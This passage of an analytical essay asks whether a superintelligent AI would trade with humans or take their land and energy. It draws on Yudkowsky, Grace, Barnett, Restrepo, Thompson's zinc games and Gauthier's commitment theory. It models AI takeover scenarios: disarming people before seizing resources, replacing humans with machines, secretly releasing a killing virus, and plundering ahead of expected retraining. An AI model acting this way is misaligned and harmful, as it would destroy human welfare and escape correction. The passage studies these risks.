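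The replacement of old breeds matters for the trade argument because a chooser that needs repairs doesn't need them from any particular person. Suppose the human's upkeep is so small that it would run the machine for only 0.01 hours. Taking it would yield 1 chip and trading would yield 2, so the chooser prefers to trade. But if the chooser could build a repair robot that used the same land and energy and did 10 repairs an hour, the robot would save it 20 chips. The chooser would then take all the human's resources for the robot, even though it wouldn't have taken them for the existing machine. The right-hand side of the condition therefore has to include the best use the chooser could ever find for the resources, minus whatever setting it up would use.

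### Sunlight and horses

Yudkowsky applies the upkeep problem to the whole Earth in his sunlight argument. He imagines superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person, enclosing the Sun in a Dyson shell that captures its light. Leaving a hole for the Earth would give up only a tiny share of that light, which he compares to $77 of Arnault's fortune. Even if the superintelligences don't care about people, humans might still hope to pay for the light.

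Yudkowsky compares this hope to a plan to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. The plan works only if Arnault values the Oreo at more than $77 and can't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use their sliver of sunlight to produce something worth more to the superintelligences than what the superintelligences could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if people could. The sliver's small share of the Sun's output doesn't help, because the trade depends on how the sliver's value compares with the value of what people would give in return.

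People could improve their position by needing less, since a lower h makes the condition easier to meet. Yudkowsky calculates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, which is a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But what people offer still has to be worth more than whatever those 800 gigawatts would otherwise produce.

Horses are the usual example of workers who failed this test. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, the historian Matthew Lowenstein follows their use over roughly 6,000 years, during most of which human progress increased the demand for them. Trains replaced horses on long journeys, but they brought so much more freight and so many more passengers to move over short distances that total demand for horses rose. People who predicted that canals, railways or bicycles would make horses obsolete were wrong for a long time. Then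 engines became better at nearly everything horses did. The American population of horses, ponies and donkeys peaked at above 25 million in 1920 and had fallen to about 3 million by 1970.

Lowenstein attributes the collapse to opportunity cost. Many people were fond of horses, and some still keep them as pets, but their fondness did not justify using huge areas of land to keep growing feed. As Yudkowsky says of the same case, it isn't always profitable to give horses enough hay to live on. In the terms used here, owners placed enough weight on horses to save a minority of them.

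An obvious weakness of the comparison is that horses never owned the fields that fed them, and they could not refuse to work, buy shares or vote. Humans currently own the land and the machines, so a chooser would have to take these from them or outcompete them. Still, technology was also good for horses for a long time, which is a reason not to assume that people's past gains from it will continue.

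### Ants, mosquitoes and Costa Rica

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this has little to do with ants being weak or useless. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, worth around $3, and might work for $5. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, such a colony could move about 70 grams a day, more than the 50 grams of crumbs she guesses are on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear the inside of pipes, look for leaks, or leave people's kitchens in return for a plate of honey in the garden.

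According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because people can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement they made five minutes ago. AI systems can talk to people, so this obstacle would not prevent trade between them. She also thinks that anyone who expects the strong to simply rob the weak misunderstands trade, because it includes services, such as cleaning a pipe, that can't be stolen the way an ant's crumbs can.

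Grace is right about the ants, but the ants in her example need very little upkeep. People have no better use for $3 worth of sugar than trading it for a day's cleaning, whereas a human needs farmland and energy that a machine could use. Ants can also do things that people can't, and Grace concedes that there may eventually be nothing people can do that AI systems can't. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while, since AI could become very powerful before it can do everything people do.

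In his comments on the MIRI essay, Matthew Barnett complains that Yudkowsky shows only that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee trade, which is much weaker than showing that trade would fail. An AI that set out to kill people for their materials would have to overcome their resistance and any laws and norms that protected them, and other AIs might afterwards consider it dangerous to deal with. It would gain little, because similar raw materials are abundant elsewhere. Barnett says the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but doesn't, presumably because the drawbacks, though small, outweigh the benefits.

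Barnett makes the same argument about mosquitoes. If people could bargain with them, supplying them with stored cattle blood would be cheaper than wiping them out, even for someone who cares nothing about mosquitoes. He thinks the obstacle is again that the two sides can't coordinate. Anyone who claims that better technology will make extermination the cheaper option needs to explain why it wouldn't make the blood cheaper too.

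Readers of the MIRI essay who defended Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently advanced technology would let an AI kill people with almost no effort or resources. They imagined an AI secretly making a virus, or microscopic machines, that killed everybody before anyone could respond. They added that the benefits might not be small either, because having more energy sooner would let the AI reach star systems that will later be out of range as the universe expands. Barnett expects such technology to develop gradually and spread widely, which would give people time to build defences. Neither side has much evidence, because the technology doesn't exist yet.

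Barnett is correct that even small losses can outweigh the benefit of taking the human's resources, if the benefit is smaller still. But much of the loss happens once, while the benefit recurs every hour. In the chips example, taking the resources yields 8 chips an hour more than trading. Even if the chooser lost 80,000 chips by taking them, it would recover the loss in 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. A one-off fight would therefore deter only a chooser that was impatient or expected to use the resources briefly. Recurring losses, such as those from other traders' permanent distrust or from punishment for taking, would be a better deterrent.

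Costa Rica is also a favourable example for Barnett, because Americans would not get a hundred times as much out of its land as Costa Ricans do. Armstrong similarly argues that most of a country's value lies in its infrastructure and population, which an invader can damage and can't quickly replace. Relations between countries are therefore weak evidence about a chooser whose machine uses the same resources far more productively than the people who hold them.

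### Wages when machines can do all the work

Economists have recently studied a milder version of the problem, in which machines can do every job but nobody takes anything by force. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect it to the dispute about ants. Even a superintelligence has opportunity costs, so it might still want to buy something from people, but that doesn't settle how much it would pay.

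*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with a growing supply of compute and artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level. Producing energy and growing food are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

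In the long run, compute is used for all bottleneck work, perhaps alongside some people. Restrepo explains that if machines specialised in some tasks and left the rest to humans, the machines' output would keep growing while the humans' output stayed the same and held everything else back. Ricardo's theory of trade allows machines to do all these tasks, because it requires only one of the two trading partners to specialise. A large enough partner makes both goods, and its costs set the price.

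Wages then depend on how much compute a person saves. For a worker whose most compute-intensive work the machines also do, the wage settles at

W = A × CEU

where A is the output from one more unit of compute and CEU, the worker's "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace that worker at the most computationally demanding task they perform. People who do only supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate it.

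The same formula applies to the chips and repairs. An hour of the human's repairs replaces 0.04 machine-hours, while an hour of the human's chip-making replaces only 0.01. The wage is based on the larger figure, so at 100 chips per machine-hour it is 4 chips an hour. The human would earn that if many machine owners competed for repairs, but the single chooser in the example paid only 2.

At 4 chips an hour, the human earns the most that trade allows, but the chooser gains nothing from the trade. Competition that raises the human's wage to that level also removes the chooser's reason to keep the human. Restrepo concludes with a similar point, that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but nobody would miss them in the AGI economy.

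He also finds that labour's share of total income falls towards zero. That share can't exceed the human fraction of all compute. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a brain, about 10²¹ for all of today's computers combined, and perhaps 10⁵⁴ for computers in the very distant future. On these figures, several billion brains still far exceed today's computers but would be a negligible part of the eventual total.

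Wages can hold up even as labor's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo shows that, under his assumptions, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, a group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and raise the economy's output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. This argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If the workers in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to compete with the machines for it. Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources, and he notes that people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce factors would still rise, as long as people owned those factors.

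In *Discussion*, a response to his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much more doubtful that workers would gain if today's partly automated economy became fully automated, since wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. They also point out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth whatever AI can do. They think the transition could be slow, because machines may remain more expensive than people for many tasks long after they are able to do them.

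Wages do worse in other models. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output depends on L + M, the sum of human labour and machines, so an extra machine is a perfect substitute for an extra worker. As machines accumulate, output grows faster and wages fall. The paper estimates that industrialisation raised the average return to labour to about twenty times subsistence, so wages could fall a long way before people couldn't live on them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that the outcome depends on how complex human tasks can be. If enough tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages may rise for ever. If complexity has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and scarce resources that can't be reproduced may worsen the fall.

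People might also remain necessary. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical work that no amount of compute can replace, and finds that human labour persists if at least one such task is essential. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of having people verify what AI systems produce. Without enough verification, the systems produce work that only looks useful. A human checker resembles the human in the off-switch game, who was valuable for knowing something the robot didn't. The checker's protection would also last only until machines could do the checking themselves.

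These results don't predict that machines will remove people. A low wage, a wage below subsistence and the loss of one's land are separate problems. In the example, the human can earn at most 4 chips an hour, while the land and energy that sustain the human are worth 10 chips an hour to a machine owner. A human who owns that land and energy can keep living there without a wage, but the machine owner would outbid a tenant, even if everyone obeyed the law and meant the tenant no harm. Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the general point that comparative advantage guarantees neither enough jobs for everyone who wants one nor any particular level of pay. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that even the blogger Noah Smith, who uses comparative advantage to argue that people will keep well-paid jobs, allows for an exception if humans and AI compete for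 a scarce resource such as energy.

Restrepo assumes that people keep what they own and receive the value of what they contribute, so we can't learn from his model whether a powerful chooser would respect either. Even if the chooser promised to, it would need some reason to keep the promise. Thompson and colleagues worry that even human owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Either policy would support a tenant whose labour no longer paid the rent, but a chooser that only wanted chips would have no reason of its own to adopt it.

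## What the human can do in response

A chooser that only wants chips has no reason of its own to leave the human anything, but the human may be able to give it one. So far the human has only waited for the decision. A real person might fight back, move away or stop working, and a chooser that foresees this has to account for it when valuing each option.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) modelled such responses in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. (He is not the Thompson who replied to Restrepo.) His chooser is an artificial superintelligence that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. To make them it needs zinc, which humans own, so it must buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with humans who can punish theft and then removes their defences one at a time.

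### Punishing a theft

At the outset, the humans can't prevent a theft, but they can respond to one. The chooser moves first and either trades or steals. If it steals, the humans either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the chooser, perhaps by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power.

Suppose the chooser gets 10 from an unpunished theft, 6 from trade, and −5 from a theft that the humans punish. The humans lose 4 if they do nothing about a theft. If they punish it, they recover the zinc and lose only 3, from carrying out the punishment.

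Thompson solves the game backwards, starting with the last move. Once a theft has happened, the humans would lose 3 by punishing and 4 by not punishing, so they punish. The chooser anticipates this, so it expects −5 from stealing and 6 from trading. It trades, and the humans never have to punish it. But if the humans would lose 5 by punishing, they would rather accept the loss of 4. The chooser then expects 10 from stealing, so it steals.

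Humans who lose 5 by punishing the chooser need a punishment that takes less from them, such as an automatic switch that cuts the chooser's power whenever zinc goes missing. A harsher penalty would not help, because even if it took 500 from the chooser, the humans would still do better by ignoring the theft, and the chooser knows that. When the chooser is unsure whether they will punish it, it should trade if it thinks the probability of punishment is above 4/15, or about 27 per cent.

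Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some theft, much as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. A chooser could take advantage of this by stealing a little at a time. If punishing a theft uses up 3 units of resources, the humans will ignore a theft that loses them 2, and then another, unless they respond to the whole series at once.

In the original choice, the human might punish the chooser by breaking the machine after being discarded. The chooser would then lose 20 units instead of gaining 80. If q is the probability of sabotage, discarding the human is worth 80 − 100q, so the chooser keeps the human when q is above 74 per cent. However, a human who cared only about resources would probably not carry out the threat, because breaking the machine recovers nothing, whereas the humans in the zinc game get their zinc back.

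The chooser could also lock the machine away before dismissing the human. The zinc game leaves out this move, which is a gap because people's power to punish gives the chooser a reason to disarm them first. Thompson accepts that punishment would fail against a chooser far stronger than any government, which could evade or undo whatever people tried.

### Leaving for a rival

Suppose punishment has no effect, but several equally strong choosers each control a territory, and people can move some of their zinc production between territories. The game now repeats, and the local chooser can also do what Thompson calls skimming, which means taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever takes everything, they leave for good.

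The chooser's decision depends on its patience. Its discount factor, δ, is the value it places today on a unit that arrives one period later. Let S be what it gets in a period when it takes everything, T what it gets by skimming, and s what it still gets in each period after people have left. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), while taking everything is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) later. Skimming is at least as good when

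δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

In other words, the extra S − T the chooser would gain today must not exceed the discounted value of the T − s it would lose in every later period.

If S is 10, T is 8 and s is 7, the chooser skims when δ is at least two-thirds. With a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 73. With a δ of 0.5, skimming is worth 16 and taking everything is worth 17, so the chooser takes everything and people leave. It doesn't buy zinc in either case, because skimming yields 8 and trade yields only 6.

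People will leave for a rival only if it would take less from them. Thompson thinks this could happen if, for example, the rival had less use for zinc or was more benevolent. The rivals must also not collude. More fundamentally, leaving hurts the chooser only if it wants what the human produces. In the original choice, the chooser is already willing to give up the human's 6 units, so the human's leaving only saves it from having to dismiss them. The rival might still matter a great deal to the human as another source of food.

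### The settled bandit

If the choosers do collude, or one of them is much stronger than the rest, people have nowhere to go. For this case, Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which asks why people would put up with a robber who never leaves. In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army to suppress bandits. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed people continuously and the bandits soon moved on.

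According to Olson, a bandit who settles down and keeps others from stealing gains when his victims produce more. Suppose people would produce 20 units a year if they could keep everything, 10 if the bandit took half, and nothing if he took it all. Taking half gives him 5 units a year. If he took four-fifths, they would produce only 4 units and he would get 3.2. A patient bandit therefore takes half, and he doesn't want anyone to murder or maim the people he takes from.

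A ruler may even spend money on his subjects. Olson calculates that a ruler who collects a third of any increase in income will pay for public goods, such as keeping the peace, until the last dollar he spends raises total income by three dollars. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf preying on elk. But the ruler also takes as much as he can without reducing his own revenue. A group with only a 1 per cent stake in a society's income has little reason to hold back until the damage it does reaches a hundred times its gain.

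Thompson's condition for the single powerful chooser is still δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, but T is now a tax that leaves people a reason to keep producing. The yield falls to s after a complete theft because people who have lost everything make less zinc. He also applies the argument to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they increased the slaves' long-run output, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. This gives the owner a reason to keep people alive and working, but not to free them.

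He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. That doesn't follow, because a mind can live for ever and still care mainly about the present. Olson observes that rulers become short-sighted when their power is insecure, and that a ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. An AI system that expected its developers to retrain it, or a rival to overtake it, would have a similar reason to take what it could now.

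Some safety researchers have suggested giving AI systems short-term preferences, so that they are less inclined to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that if such a system became powerful anyway, its impatience would give it more reason to plunder.

### Holding back output

In his last and bleakest version of the model, people can neither punish the chooser nor escape it. It can take from them only once, so it has no future tax revenue to protect. People can still decline to produce the zinc.

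This idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of middlemen, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled into the interior to get ivory, rubber and beeswax. They were often better armed than the villages they visited and could retreat towards the coast with whatever they stole. The villagers couldn't easily pursue them and couldn't move away.

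The villagers responded by keeping very little in stock. They left the rubber in the forest and asked for payment in advance, in goods such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol that they would soon use up. The traders then waited months or years for delivery. Credit left a caravan little to steal but still let it trade. It also gave the traders a reason to want their debtors alive, since a dead villager could not deliver the ivory he owed. Leeson argues that the traders therefore had reason to deter other caravans from attacking those villages.

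Thompson turns this into a game in which the humans move first. If they produce plenty of zinc, the chooser steals it for 10. If they produce only enough for themselves, it has three options. It can steal what little there is for a payoff of, say, 1, ignore them and use its time elsewhere for 3, or pay in advance and receive zinc worth 6 later. If β is the value it places now on a unit that arrives after the delay, the advance is worth 6β to it. The general condition for paying is

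β ≥ I/E

where I is the payoff from ignoring the humans and E the payoff from trade. Here the threshold is 3/6, or 0.5. A chooser with a β of 0.8 pays, because 4.8 is more than 3. A chooser with a β of 0.4 leaves the humans alone at subsistence. The humans deliver what they promised because the chooser would otherwise come back and take what they have.

Withholding output also requires less cooperation than punishment does. A village that leaves its rubber in the trees protects itself whether or not the next village does the same. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, but Olson points out that in a population of a million, a typical person who helps provide a public benefit bears the whole burden of helping and receives about a millionth of the gain. Few people will volunteer to punish a superintelligence for so small a share, so punishment needs a government.

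Leeson's history also shows that the method fails for wealth such as slaves and cattle, which villages could not hide as they could rubber. The travellers' reports rarely mention credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were the main trade. They mention it often in the second half, after Portugal's colony of Angola had banned the slave trade and ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. Where much of a village's wealth was in people and livestock, patient traders might still prefer credit, but impatient ones would plunder. Such villages charged the patient traders tribute, which helped cover their losses to the impatient ones.

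In the zinc game, suppose the humans can't reduce the amount worth stealing below 4. The chooser then pays in advance only if β is at least 4/6, or about 0.67. If the humans can't reduce it below 6, the chooser won't pay in advance, however patient it is. This is a serious problem for a human facing a more productive machine, because the chooser may want the land and energy that keep the human alive. Those already exist, so the human can't withhold them by refusing to work.

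### When the chooser can replace the humans

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't credibly punish the chooser, they can't leave, and the chooser is too impatient to care about what they would produce later. He infers that misalignment (when an AI system has goals its designers did not intend) and overwhelming strength are not enough to cause catastrophe.

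But none of his games lets the chooser replace the humans as producers. It can trade with them, steal from them, skim or tax their output, or ignore them, but it can't remove them from the mines and use machines instead. He explains in a footnote that a superintelligence would value human output even if it could make zinc better itself, because its computing power might be more useful for designing nanomachines. This is comparative advantage again, and it leaves out the other uses for the resources that sustain the humans.

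No published critique seems to address the paper by name, so Thompson has had none to answer. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced his abstract and welcomed the paper as a contribution to a literature that needs building, but did not assess the argument. A year earlier, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky had attacked the premise in the footnote, objecting that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes the weaker side will continue to exist.

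Suppose that after taking everything, the chooser can replace the humans with machines that work their land and mines and yield M in each later period. If M is larger than s, M takes the place of s in the condition. With the earlier figures of 10 for taking everything and 8 for taxing, the patience needed to spare the humans rises quickly as M grows.

| Machines' yield per period (M) | The chooser spares the humans if δ is at least |
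|---|---|
| 7 or less | 0.67 |
| 7.5 | 0.80 |
| 7.9 | 0.95 |
| 8 or more | No δ below 1 is enough |

Thompson's result therefore holds only while the chooser gets more from the humans' resources by taxing the humans than by using machines. Payment in advance has the same limit. If the chooser can get at least as much from its own machines while ignoring the humans as it would from trade, I is at least as large as E, and the chooser never pays.

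The chips example is beyond that limit. Even forced labour saves the chooser less than the machine could make with the human's upkeep, so patience would not protect the human there. The argument for taxing holds only where the upkeep has no better use. Olson makes a similar point about hunter-gatherers, who had little or no incentive to keep captives because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile.

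Replacement can also reverse the effect of patience. Suppose the machines yield 9 in each later period, but seizing the mines and installing the machines costs 20 at the start. The chooser gets 10 − 20 = −10 in the first period instead of the 8 it would get from taxing, and 1 more than the tax in every later period. With a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 80 and replacing the humans 71, so it taxes them. With a δ of 0.99, taxing is worth 800 and replacing them 881, so it replaces them. Thompson expects a long horizon to protect people, but in this case it makes replacing them worthwhile.

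He does briefly consider a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal but might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since a self-sufficient chooser has no use for their zinc and a chooser that wants their land can take it.

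Punishment can work even if the chooser wants nothing the humans make. A fixed fine becomes less effective as machines improve, because the gain from replacing people grows. Taking the machine away works better because the chooser loses more when the machine is more productive. But the humans must still be able to take it away after the chooser has had time to prepare, and doing so must harm them less than giving in would.

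## Whether a commitment can bind a chooser without feelings

A human who could never take the machine away might still get something from the chooser by bargaining before the machine exists. Suppose the chooser has only the human, who yields a net 6 units, and only the human knows how to build the machine. The human offers to build the machine and then leave, in return for 30 of the 80 units it will yield. The chooser would end up with 50 units instead of 6, and the human would have 30 units to live on.

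Once the machine is running, the chooser can keep all 80 units or hand over 30 and keep 50. Handing over the 30 can no longer affect whether the human builds the machine, so a chooser that works out its best action afresh at that point keeps all 80. A human who foresees this won't build the machine, and the chooser stays at 6 units.

A commitment is a disposition or arrangement that keeps the chooser to a course of action even when it would gain more at that moment by abandoning it. The chooser could deposit the 30 units with a trusted third party before the work starts, or sign a contract that a court would enforce. Neither arrangement requires feelings, because both work by changing what the chooser would gain from cheating. But this chooser has only 6 units to deposit, and no court could enforce a contract against a strong enough chooser. The human would then have to rely on the chooser's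 disposition to hand over the units.

### The hitchhiker and the driver

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives the standard example. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises that if she drives him home, he will pay her a large reward when they arrive. He never does anything he believes will be worse for him, and paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he won't pay. He can't lie convincingly, so the driver knows it too, and he spends the night in the desert.

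LessWrong Wiki's *Parfit's hitchhiker* quotes a version by Yudkowsky with higher stakes. The driver can read tiny facial expressions and asks for $100 from a cash machine in town. The hitchhiker says yes, but the driver sees that he is lying and leaves him to die.

Parfit argues that the hitchhiker can't simply decide to pay, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. A mind that will reconsider in town, and knows how it will reason there, can't sincerely promise anything it will later want to withhold.

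A commitment to pay can help the hitchhiker even if the driver sometimes misjudges people. Suppose rescue is worth 1,000 units to the hitchhiker, being left behind is worth 0, and the driver asks for 100. She judges correctly with probability a, whether or not the hitchhiker would pay. A hitchhiker who would pay can expect 900a units, and one who wouldn't can expect 1,000 × (1 − a). Being someone who would pay is better when a exceeds about 53 per cent. If the driver is right nine times in ten, a hitchhiker who would pay can expect 810 units, and one who wouldn't can expect 100.

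People in this position often pay out of guilt or pride. A chooser without feelings needs something else to do the same job.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that reason could bind a chooser to a commitment. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for itself at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could do better by exploiting them, and defects against the rest. As Darwall (2022) describes the theory, the constraint applies only to mutually beneficial agreements in a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under the theory, a person should maximise her own utility in all other situations.

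Gauthier asked which disposition would serve an agent better among strangers whose characters it can partly read. The payoffs run from 1 for exploiting a cooperator down to 0 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation gives each party u₂, and mutual defection gives each u₁, with u₂ larger than u₁. Three probabilities then matter:

- r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.
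- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and exploits it.

If nobody cooperates, everybody gets u₁. A constrained maximiser gains u₂ − u₁ over this baseline when it meets another of its kind and they cooperate, which happens with probability rp. It loses u₁ when a defector exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Its expected utility is therefore

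u₁ + rp(u₂ − u₁) − (1 − r)qu₁

A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u₁ whenever it meets a constrained maximiser and fools it, so its expected utility is

u₁ + rq(1 − u₁)

The constrained maximiser does better if its gain from cooperation exceeds its losses to defectors plus what it could have gained by exploiting others:

rp(u₂ − u₁) > rq(1 − u₁) + (1 − r)qu₁

Dividing both sides by rq(u₂ − u₁) gives Gauthier's condition:

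p/q > (1 − u₁)/(u₂ − u₁) + (1 − r)u₁/(r(u₂ − u₁))

If u₂ is 2/3, u₁ is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3. Constrained maximisers must therefore be more than three times as likely to cooperate with each other as to be exploited by a defector. The table shows the expected utilities when p is 0.6.

| Chance of being fooled (q) | p/q | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
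|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.383 | 0.433 |

The ratio must also be higher when constrained maximisers make up less of the population. With the same payoffs, it must exceed 2.1 if nine-tenths of the population are constrained maximisers, and 11 if only one-tenth are. A lone constrained maximiser can only lose, because it has nobody to cooperate with.

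The formula leaves out some accidents, such as one constrained maximiser cooperating while the other mistakes it for a defector. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds accidental exploitation to the model but finds a more serious fault, arguing that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats r as fixed, but if everybody were choosing a disposition, r would depend on what they all chose. This is a problem for Gauthier because he wanted to derive morality from the choices of rational agents. It matters less for a chooser facing one human, who may well follow a simple rule such as dealing only with those who seem honest.

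Gauthier also has to explain why the chooser shouldn't just appear trustworthy. Parfit points out that this would be even better for the chooser than being trustworthy, since a convincing fraud gets the benefits of agreements and breaks them when doing so is to its advantage. Gauthier answers that people are translucent, meaning that others can see their intentions well enough that they can expect to do worse by fraud than by keeping their agreements. An AI system might be much harder to read than a person, or easier if someone can inspect its code. This would make q in the formula higher or lower.

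### Whether it is rational to pay in town

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because having it gives the highest utility one can get in practice. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit accepted that such a disposition could be worth acquiring, but denied that acting on it must then be rational.

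Parfit's best-known counterexample, which he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a robbery. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and will probably kill the whole family even if the man complies. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats cannot influence him. Parfit thinks it is rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is irrational.

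Gauthier replied that the mad acts were rational because they convinced the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) therefore changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. If the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he gains nothing. On Gauthier's view the burning would still be rational because it comes from a useful disposition, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe.

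Parfit imagines two people on an island. One has a bomb and has made himself carry out every threat he makes. The other has made himself ignore every threat, to avoid becoming the first man's slave. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, the second man should refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition to ignore threats. Gauthier once accepted this but later retreated, holding that a person should act on a disposition only if he still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Even on the revised view, the man should refuse to give up the coconut and die.

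Gauthier could retreat again and say that a disposition justifies an act only while it is still useful to have. That would spare the man on the island, but it would also free the hitchhiker from paying. By the time he reaches town, his disposition has already got him the lift and can now only make him pay $100.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle separates the intention from the act even more sharply. A billionaire offers somebody a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. She would be paid in the morning and keep the money whether or not she drinks. By the afternoon, she would have no reason to drink. She can foresee this at midnight, so it seems that she can't form the intention, even if she wants the money. Kavka concluded that reasons for having an intention are not enough to produce one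 if there are no reasons for the act itself.

Under Gauthier's revised view she should drink the toxin, because being disposed to drink it has made her a million dollars richer, but under the further retreat she shouldn't. The puzzle is harder than the hitchhiker's for anyone who thinks promises are owed to somebody, since nobody is harmed if she pours the toxin away.

Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they accepted his theory of rationality than if they accepted the usual one, on which a rational act is the one expected to benefit the agent most. Darwall notes that Gauthier concluded from this that his theory was correct, not merely useful to believe. Parfit answers with an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The two theories conflict, so if the usual theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the usual theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs would be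 rational under it. A demon could reward people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, but the belief would still be false.

Gauthier also argued, in a debate about nuclear deterrence, that if a policy is rational, the actions necessary to it can't be irrational. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the disposition to act, and that the disadvantageous acts are unwelcome side effects of that disposition. This reply is harder to apply to the hitchhiker, because the driver reads people so well that nobody can have the disposition and then not pay. But Parfit can accept that the disposition and the payment are inseparable. He denies only that an act becomes rational because the agent's disposition makes it unavoidable.

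Parfit thinks that a self-interested person whose intentions others can read has good reason to make himself trustworthy, if he can. A machine might do this by editing its own code before it meets the driver, and it would then pay in town whether or not paying is rational. Predicting what it will do therefore depends less on whether paying is rational than on whether the edit lasts. Parfit observes that a trustworthy person would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break a promise. A program that can add a rule can usually delete it, so the driver would have to know that this program can't or won't do so.

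### Resolute choice and functional decision theory

Two other accounts try to explain how a reasoning mind could keep its word without first damaging or locking part of itself. The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished sophisticated choosers from resolute ones. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it won't pay in town, so it rules out every plan that involves paying. A resolute chooser picks the plan that looks best at the outset, which here is to get the lift and pay, and later carries it out because it adopted that plan, without needing a drug or a deposit. McClennen argues that resolute choosers do better by their own standards, since they don't have to give up good deals or spend resources on binding themselves. A critic can still ask, as Parfit would, why having adopted a plan yesterday is a reason to lose $100 today.

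According to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, the hitchhiker should ask which output of his decision procedure would have the best results, counting everything that depends on it. The driver's prediction depends on it because the driver models how the hitchhiker decides, so the same procedure is at work in the driver's model and later in town. If the output is "pay", the driver predicts payment and rescues him. Otherwise, the driver leaves him in the desert.

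Causal decision theory, the standard rival, evaluates an act only by what it can cause. Paying in town can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so a causal reasoner would keep the money. The driver knows this, so the reasoner never gets to town. A chooser can maximise expected utility under either theory, but the theories assign different probabilities to the outcomes of a given action.

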